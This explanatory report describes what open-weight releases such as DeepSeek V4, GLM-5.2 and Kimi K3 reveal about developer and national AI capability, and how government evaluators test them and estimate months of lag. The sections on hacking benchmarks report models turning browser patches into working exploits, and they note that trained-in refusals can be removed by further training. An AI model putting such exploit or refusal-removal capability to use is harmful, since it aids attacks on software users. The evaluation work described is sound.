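# What open-weight AI model releases reveal about the capabilities of a developer or a state

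## What is published, and what outsiders infer from it

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. A computer predicts the next piece of text at trillions of points in a huge collection of text and code, compares each prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Anyone who has the trained weights, the matching code and enough hardware can run the model.

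Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers. Such a model is closed, and outsiders can use it only through an API (application programming interface) or not at all. Other developers release open-weight models by uploading the weights to a public site, most often Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. People who download a model can test it for as long as they like, examine its internals and train it further.

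Rival companies and foreign governments use a release to estimate how good the developer's best system is, and how good the best system in the developer's country is. This is difficult mainly because the released model is neither of those systems.

### The main releases, 2023 to 2026

Early on, many Chinese labs built their models on Llama, the open-weight series from the US company Meta, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. By 2026 Chinese companies were publishing most of the open models that foreign governments worried about.

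- 2023: Llama 2, from Meta. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it the first open model to approach the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time.
- January 2025: DeepSeek R1, from a start-up in Hangzhou. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek V4, a preview in two sizes, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights.
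- 16 June 2026: GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, under a licence with almost no restrictions.
- 27 July 2026: Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, with 2.8 trillion weights.
- August 2026: Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but published the weights only after two weeks of safety testing with outside partners.
- Early November 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot put on Hugging Face after first offering the model as a service, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) records.

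### What is in the download

DeepSeek V4 is a fairly complete example. DeepSeek published four sets of weights, a base model and a post-trained model in each of two sizes. The base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, which for V4 used more than 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Because DeepSeek published the base models, outsiders can do their own post-training instead of starting from DeepSeek's post-trained version.

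The files are large. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). GLM-5.2 has only 753 billion weights, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3, but its files are nearly as large because they store each weight at higher precision. This works out to about 16 bits per weight, compared with about four and a half for Kimi K3. Developers use lower precision so that a model needs less memory. They also use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. In the larger DeepSeek V4, that part is 49 billion of 1.6 trillion weights. Even so, models of this size need a server full of specialised chips.

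Developers publish a short configuration file with the weights. It lists the model's dimensions, which software needs to load the weights correctly, and analysts can read design details from it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, took the size of GLM-5.2's vocabulary, 154,880 tokens, from this file. DeepSeek also supplied scripts that turn a conversation into the exact string of text that V4 expects. These scripts matter because a tester who formats the input wrongly may get worse answers and blame the model.

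The model card, a release's documentation page, usually contains a description, recommended settings and the developer's own test scores. The card for *GLM-5.3* has long footnotes on how Z.ai ran each test, including the time limits, the agent software around the model and the number of attempts. Outsiders need those details to reproduce a score, because the same weights can score quite differently under other settings.

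Open-weight licences vary in how much they restrict use. DeepSeek (2026) released V4's weights and code under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits nearly any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it sells access to hosted models and its revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months. That clause does not apply to a government laboratory that only wants to test the model.

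Some developers publish a technical report with the weights, explaining how they built the model. DeepSeek wrote one for V4, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot published a detailed report with Kimi K3 and released three pieces of its training infrastructure. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai pointed readers to its report on GLM-5, an earlier model in the series.

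### What developers leave out

The largest omission is the training data. DeepSeek's documentation for V4 says only that the data for the first stage of training includes public material from the internet and material licensed from other companies. This is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland did publish a model together with its data and training code, but such releases are rare, which is why careful writers say "open weight" and not "open source".

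A release usually also lacks the full training code and anything the developer made afterwards. DeepSeek V4's files were released in April, and by 13 August a newer version of the larger model was on Hugging Face, according to NVIDIA (2026). Anyone who used the April files to judge DeepSeek in September was therefore judging an old model.

### How this differs from access through an API

An API gives outsiders little more than the model's answers. The provider can change the model behind the API, sometimes without notice, so tests run in March and June may not be testing the same system. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which compares a closed and an open model as stand-ins for survey respondents, notes that researchers can keep a fixed version of open weights and rerun it indefinitely, whereas hosted versions can change over time.

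Providers also put safeguards around a hosted model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report on DeepSeek's new risk policy, points out that these safeguards are not included with the weights. Testing the weights directly is therefore a better way to learn what the model can do than testing through the API, which measures the model and its filters together. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines also keeps its questions secret from the developer.

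Developers often offer a model as a service before they publish its weights. Z.ai gave paying subscribers access to GLM-5.2 three days before it published the weights. Moonshot waited eleven days to publish the weights of Kimi K3, and at the launch Axios warned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls all access to the model. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, so testers without their own server could choose among hosts.

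### From the files to the country: four quantities

Once testers have downloaded a model and scored it, separating four quantities helps show what the score implies about the developer and its country. Each quantity concerns one skill, such as writing software or finding security flaws, measured on one scale at one date.

- R is the measured score of the released model.
- C is the most that those weights can do.
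- D is the best system the developer could field, whether or not it has released that system.
- S is the best system that any organisation in the country could field, the state included.

The inference rests on one chain:

R ≤ C ≤ D ≤ S

R should not exceed C because a test is only one attempt to get a good performance out of the weights. The prompts may be clumsy, the tools poor or the time limit too short. Improving on such an attempt is called elicitation, and it can include further training. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in every field the company trained for. The weights that Moonshot published in July could therefore evidently support higher scores than they received that month. C does need some limit on effort, though, because unlimited further training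 would in effect produce a new model, and the question would lose its meaning.

C should not exceed D because the developer has the same files as everyone else and can do anything with them that an outsider can. It also has its unpublished data and code, and perhaps a newer model, since companies finish training well before they release. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between OpenAI completing GPT-4 and launching it. A developer can also weaken a model on purpose before releasing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot did this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights, so D may well exceed C on that skill.

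An outsider with far more chips than the developer, or better training methods, might get more capability from the weights than the developer could, which would make C larger than D. The inequality is guaranteed only if C is limited to what outsiders can achieve with resources and methods the developer could also have used.

D cannot exceed S, because the developer is one of the organisations in the country and S is set by the best system among all of them. But S covers what a country has, which may include systems it could not have built alone. When a Chinese lab trained a model on top of Llama, the release showed that China had a system of that quality, but not whether a Chinese lab could have built one from scratch.

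Put together, the chain makes R a lower bound on everything to its right. If a model scores 60 on some scale, its developer can field a system worth at least 60, and so can its country. If it scores 20, the developer may still have a system worth 60 in the next room. The distance that an analyst would like to know is

S − R = (C − R) + (D − C) + (S − D)

and each bracket is zero or more. Work on the files can shrink the uncertainty about C − R, because testers can keep trying to get more out of the weights. It does very little for the other two brackets, so no amount of testing yields an upper bound.

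When a country's companies have released several models, the best score among them sets the lower bound on the country's capability, and a weak new release does not reduce it. The bound also applies from slightly before the release date. Z.ai must have had a system as good as GLM-5.2 by 13 June, when subscribers began to use it, and probably for some time before that.

### When the measured score is too high

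The weak point of the chain is R ≤ C. Suppose the 500 mathematics problems in a test, and their solutions, are on web pages that the developer collected for training. The model may then recall the solutions and score 90, but manage only 60 on fresh problems of the same difficulty. R is then larger than C, and 90 is not a valid lower bound for the developer or the country. Researchers call this contamination. Outsiders can seldom rule it out by inspection, because developers do not publish their training data.

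The usual remedy for leaked questions is a held-out benchmark, a test whose questions are not public. If leaks inflate public scores, open models should do worse on held-out tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks and puts open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The wider gap suggests that leaks inflate public scores but doesn't prove it, because the private tests may happen to measure skills at which open models are weaker. A developer can also raise a public score without leaked questions by training on tasks that closely imitate the test, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy.

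Agents can also find answers during the test itself. When Z.ai tested GLM-5.3's ability to find software vulnerabilities, it removed the version history from the test machines and blocked most of the internet, to stop the model from looking up the solutions.

### Why a rival government cares

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and wants to know whether the restrictions hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek R1 was awkward evidence. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) recounts that technical commentators credited the model's low cost partly to clever engineering under the export controls. According to Stanford HAI, participants in the wider American debate had not expected the company's success. R1 raised the lower bound on what a Chinese company could produce despite the controls.

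Governments also ask narrower questions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that US and UK government institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026. Such a team might ask whether the model can turn a published security fix into a working attack before users receive the update. Software makers often publish the corrected code some days before the update reaches people's machines, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the correction to the flaw.

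Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks for roughly 1,000 dollars each. A government can infer with some confidence that the model's developer, Z.ai, and therefore at least one organisation in China, has this ability, as does everyone else with the files and the hardware to run them. Browser makers have good reason to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users.

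If GLM-5.3 had failed, the government would have learned much less. The testers might have prompted it badly, or Z.ai or another Chinese organisation might have had a stronger model in house. A failure by Kimi K3.1 Pro would be even weaker evidence about Moonshot's abilities, because the company had reduced that skill before publishing the model.

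## How evaluators test a downloaded model

The most detailed public accounts of testing a downloaded model come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small US government office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It published the evaluations discussed here under that name, but by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI runs the same tests on American and Chinese models, so their scores are comparable.

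Two of CAISI's evaluations are detailed enough to follow from start to finish. The first came out on 1 May 2026 and covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger of the two V4 models. The second is *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI completed it on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights, and published it on 17 July, according to the release note (CAISI, 2026).

### Getting the model to run properly

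CAISI downloads the weights from Hugging Face and loads them onto its own cloud-based servers. When it tested GLM-5.2, it sent no questions to Z.ai's API or to any other company that hosts the model. It can't download the weights of closed American models, so it tests those through cloud APIs.

The centre then has to choose a numerical precision. Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 at 16 bits per weight (FP16) and in a version rounded to 8 bits (FP8). CAISI tested the FP8 version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. That makes sense for measuring the product people use, but FP16 would be slightly safer for finding the most the weights can do, since rounding can reduce accuracy somewhat.

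After that come the settings, and here CAISI follows the developer's recommendations:

- the context length, which is how much text the model can take in at once
- the maximum length of an answer
- temperature and top_p, two numbers that control how much chance enters into the choice of each token
- the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation
- whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in the conversation
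- how long the model may think before it answers, which CAISI sets to the maximum.

The thinking setting can change a model's score substantially. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro in each mode on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model scores 72.9% with thinking turned off, 89.1% on the high setting and 90.1% on the maximum, so a tester who left thinking off would have underestimated it by about 17 points.

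The centre first checks its set-up by trying to reproduce a score the developer has published. DeepSeek reported 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond for V4 Pro, and CAISI measured 90.4%. For GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's results, on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. These matches make a serious configuration error unlikely, and for GLM-5.2 they also suggest that rounding to FP8 did little harm.

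The check could still miss a small loss of quality, because CAISI's GPQA-Diamond scores have a standard error of about two points. Both tests also consist of short questions with a single answer. A model can pass them and still run badly as an agent, for example because the software mishandles its tool commands over a long session.

Even the wording of a prompt can change a model's score. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai's model page that sets the format of the reply: an explanation, then the exact answer, then a confidence score. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 averaged about 97% on the three mathematics tests with the prompt, so it would have averaged roughly 87 to 92% without it. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, averaged about 92% in the May evaluation. A tester who didn't know about the prompt could have concluded that GLM-5.2, China's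 best open model, was no better at mathematics than GPT-5.4 mini.

### Budgets and agent software

Many of the more revealing tests give the model a task instead of a question. The model writes a command, a program called the scaffold, or agent software, runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of budget. CAISI uses the same simple scaffold for every model, the ReAct agent built into Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

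The centre also limits how much text a model can process on each task. It counts in "weighted tokens", which CAISI defines as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, while total input counts it again every time the model rereads it. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. Rereading gets a low weight, which fits how little computation it needs. The server can reuse its earlier work, and DeepSeek charges less than 1% of its normal input price for rereading. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, receives 300,000 tokens of new text, and rereads so often that its total input reaches 10 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 469,000, just under the limit of 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The limit is one million on two harder tests, PortBench and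 CTF-Archive-Diamond.

Fixed budgets and shared software make comparisons between models fair, but they can keep a model from performing at its best. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified, according to SemiAnalysis's collection of developers' scores, while CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the system prompt, the scaffold and the token budget. Both numbers could be correct. CAISI's 74% is better for comparing V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, because Opus 4.6 scored 79% under the same conditions. DeepSeek's 80.6% is more informative as a lower bound on what the weights can do, provided that DeepSeek ran the test honestly and the model had not seen the answers.

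### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The table combines percentage scores from the May and July evaluations. The two held-out tests are PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2.

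| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | public | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | public | 96 | 98 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
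| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | public | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | public | not run | 21 | not listed | 41 |
| PortBench (software) | held out | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | held out | 46 | not run | 63 | 79 |

On science and mathematics, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are nearly tied, and V4 Pro is often slightly ahead. Opus 4.6 scores higher on the held-out tests. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version works. V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles that a limited number of outside parties may have seen, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

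DeepSeek and CAISI agree where they ran the same question-and-answer test. DeepSeek's model card gives Opus 4.6 a score of 91.3% on GPQA-Diamond, and CAISI's figure is 91%. The card also shows V4 Pro slightly behind Opus 4.6 on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, V4 Pro scored 37.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 40.0%. The dispute over two months or eight comes mostly from the choice of tests and isn't evidence that DeepSeek invented its scores.

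Leaked questions may be inflating the public scores, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because V4 Pro also trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose 285 hacking challenges are public. That test and PortBench both require long stretches of work as an agent, whereas the near-ties come from tests with short answers, so V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks. The mathematics tests are also too easy to separate strong models, since every model in the table scores above 90%.

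Some of the scores are less certain than they look. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the full score of 32% statistically. On PortBench, V4 Pro's score has a standard error of 5.4 points. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 is similar to the 4.0 points for its successor, Opus 4.8, the 16-point gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 is about 2.4 standard errors. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could easily be 8 points or 24.

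CAISI also compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found of similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The calculation uses the developers' list prices, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek spends to run the model.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and that its coding ability was roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI thought the first claim was probably right but disagreed with the second, because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, far below the 60% scored by Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named. Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The gap was smaller on the public SWE-Bench Verified, where GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. Over the whole suite, CAISI judged GLM-5.2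 similar to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at the time, but it did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, where the two-point difference was well within the margin of error. The progress between April and June was in hacking, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with an estimated 32% for V4 Pro.

Z.ai had published no results on hacking benchmarks, so CAISI's independent evaluation supplied evidence that the developer had not. One of its tests was ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches per flaw, from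 triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the available milestones, Opus 4.8 reached 38%, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, reached 57%.

A model might score low on such a test simply because it refused to help. CAISI checked for this on ten of the ExploitBench tasks, and GLM-5.2 never refused, so refusals probably don't explain its ExploitBench score. It did refuse most of a separate set of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose.

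CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found the same for short, narrow tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5. Agreement between two governments' testers is reassuring, although they work together and share some software.

### Who chooses the tests

A tester who knows a model's weaknesses can choose tests that make it look further behind than it is. CAISI is open to this suspicion because it belongs to a government that is competing with China. When NIST published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it quoted the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House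 office, and that critics feared political influence over CAISI's findings.

CAISI says it committed to its overall benchmark suite beforehand and did not select benchmarks based on results. If so, it could not have run thirty tests on V4 Pro and published only the nine on which the model did worst. But the evaluation does not include a date for the commitment or a list published in advance, so readers have to take CAISI's word for it.

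Committing to a suite early also doesn't guarantee that it is a fair sample of what models do. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI used eight benchmarks. The suite for V4 Pro kept four of them and added five new ones. V4 Pro's three largest gaps behind Opus 4.6 are all on the new tests. An innocent explanation is that old tests stop being useful. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test that CAISI dropped from the later suite, all seven models in the December comparison scored between 85% and 91%.

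The overall result also depends on how the fields are weighted. CAISI weights its five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in V4 Pro's results, counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics and science could reasonably use the same scores to place V4 Pro much closer to the American models. CAISI's chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's also includes only the tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The overall estimate uses the full suite, but a reader who looks only at that chart gets a one-sided impression.

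Outsiders can check part of this, since they have the same weights and the public questions. They can't rerun PortBench, which is kept private because publishing it would spoil it as a held-out test. The best available check is to compare CAISI's result with other people's private tests, and the eight in *How far behind are open models?* support it. That makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of two tests.

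### What the weights add to API testing

Evaluators can learn less about a model when they don't have its weights. British and American evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and ran only "a selective set of cyber evaluations" because of how the model was hosted (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

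CAISI tested the April preview of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek replaced in August. Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a copy of the later model card, describes much better agent abilities, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 37.7% to 42.7%. CAISI's results are therefore a poor guide to the newer model on agent tasks, where the preview was weak. Anyone who kept the April files can still repeat the public tests.

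Repeating a test on fixed weights also helps show how much the test procedure affects a score. CAISI's July assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, UK AISI / CAISI reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. If both teams used the same published weights, the difference must come from the set-up, the scoring or chance. With a closed model, the provider could also have updated the model without announcing it.

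Filters on a provider's server also complicate testing. CAISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those filters disabled, which the public cannot do. A developer is unlikely to disable them for an evaluator in a rival country, but an evaluator with open weights can run the model without the provider's server. The downloaded model still contains any refusals the developer trained into it. Further training can remove these refusals, but CAISI left them in place for every model.

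Keeping test questions secret may matter most to a government. An agency may be unable to send an API a question that describes an unfixed software flaw or draws on classified knowledge of weapons. Held-out benchmarks need protection too. CAISI's procedure keeps its PortBench tasks from Chinese developers, but the tasks do pass through the cloud services that host the American models.

Evaluators need powerful hardware to run large downloaded models themselves. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* lists only data-centre chips as supported for V4 Pro, among them the H200, which CAISI used. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a typical server with eight of them has about 1,130 gigabytes. GLM-5.2 needs about 750 gigabytes in FP8, so it fits on one such server with room left for the conversations it is processing. GLM-5.2's FP16 version and Kimi K3 each take up more than 1,500 gigabytes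 and need two servers. Evaluators also need engineers to keep the model running correctly, which the provider does for API users.

API testing is cheap by comparison. Even if a model used its full token budget on each of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, and all of those tokens were output, the bill would be about $1,000 at DeepSeek's list price of $3.48 per million tokens. The low cost matters for an office like CAISI, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News.

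Testers can avoid the cost of hardware by running an open-weight model through an outside host. The host can then see the test questions, though the developer cannot. The host may also have rounded the weights further or chosen different settings. CAISI avoided such hosts and warns that tests run through them may give different results, particularly on safeguards and security.

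## Turning test scores into months behind the frontier

CAISI concluded from its nine benchmarks that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. To estimate the gap, it reduced each model's results to a single ability score, plotted the leading models' scores against their release dates, and found when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. Other groups use similar methods, and their estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months.

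### One score per model

An average of the raw percentages would be a poor measure of ability, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models take all of them. CAISI instead uses an approach inspired by item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from exam design. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

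p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them from the record of which models solved which tasks. For the V4 Pro estimate, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Two models that took different tests can still be compared on the same scale if enough other models' results link those tests.

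The gap between two models is easiest to read in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If model A is abler than model B, the formula makes A's odds higher by the same factor on every task, easy or hard. CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds, as in chess ratings:

ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)

V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times (10^1.15) V4 Pro's. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 50%, 90% and 99% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7%, 39% and 88% of the time, respectively. The same gap looks much smaller on easy tasks than on hard ones, which helps explain the near-ties on the mathematics tests.

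Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between the scores has a margin of error of about 40 points, and the factor of 14 could be from 11 to 18.

The assumption that one number can describe a model is a bigger worry. On FrontierScience, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 74%, an odds ratio of 1.3. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, they scored 79% and 46%, a ratio of 4.4. Benchmark averages will always show a smaller ratio than single tasks do, because they include tasks that both models find trivial and tasks that neither can do. Even so, a factor of 14 is hard to believe for science. V4 Pro's 800 is a compromise between fields where it nearly matched GPT-5.5 and fields where it was far behind, and it depends on CAISI's decision to weight five fields equally.

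### From points to months

To get a lag, CAISI fits a straight line through the scores of the leading American models, with release dates along the bottom, and a second line for the Chinese models. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points on a given date. The horizontal distance is the lag: how far back one has to go to find American models at the current Chinese level. If the American line rises by b points a month, then

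lag in months = gap in points / b

If GPT-5.5 lies exactly on the American line, a gap of 460 points and a lag of eight months mean that the frontier was gaining about 58 points a month. If the frontier had been gaining 115 points a month, the same gap would have been a lag of four months. A country can therefore halve its lag without getting any closer in ability, because its rival has sped up.

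A new leading model can also widen the gap in points without changing the lag in months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, one day before DeepSeek released V4. V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 and 199 behind Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February and which scored 999. The lag was the same with either comparison because American models had passed V4 Pro's level around August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

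*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag without a trend line. It counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the day the first publicly available closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. After a release, the lag grows by one day per day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although its score had not changed.

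Task length makes a lag of a few months more concrete. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best closed model can do a 12-hour task half the time, an open model 4.4 months behind can do a task of about 7 hours half the time.

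None of these figures is a forecast. An eight-month lag in April 2026 means that V4 Pro had matched the American frontier of August 2025. Whether DeepSeek would match GPT-5.5 by December depended on how fast it improved from then on.

### The published estimates

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the best closed models since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap. For a while in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found a gap of four months.

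The 17-benchmark study that compared public and private tests measured the lag one threshold at a time. Each lag was the time between a closed model first passing a score, such as 45% on a benchmark, and an open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later. The study's figures for the two kinds of test are based on about 110 such measurements.

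Two groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag in hacking alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such figure in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimating that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI followed in October with a cyber version of its index. GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

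| Source and date | Tests | Open models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general index | best open models since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general index | best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | nine benchmarks in five fields, two held out | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| 17-benchmark study, 2026 | nine public benchmarks | first open model past each threshold | 4 to 6 |
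| 17-benchmark study, 2026 | eight private benchmarks | first open model past each threshold | 8 to 10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | general suite | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, 2025 (internal) | hacking | models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
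| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

The two lags in months come from the release dates of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the models CAISI named as equals of GLM-5.2. CAISI didn't state the lags in months itself.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain, so it recalculates its index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Kimi K2.6's margin of error ran from 148 to 159, so it could easily pass under this generous rule. If Epoch AI had required the open model's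 best estimate to be higher, it would have estimated a gap of six months instead of four, which is halfway to CAISI's estimate of eight.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the remaining difference. In the 17-benchmark study, the private tests showed nearly twice the lag of the public ones. Epoch AI's index relies on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low for that reason. CAISI's suite included two held-out tests, and V4 Pro did badly on both. The lag on private tests may be too high, because many of them are run on open models served by outside hosts, which can make a model look worse than it is.

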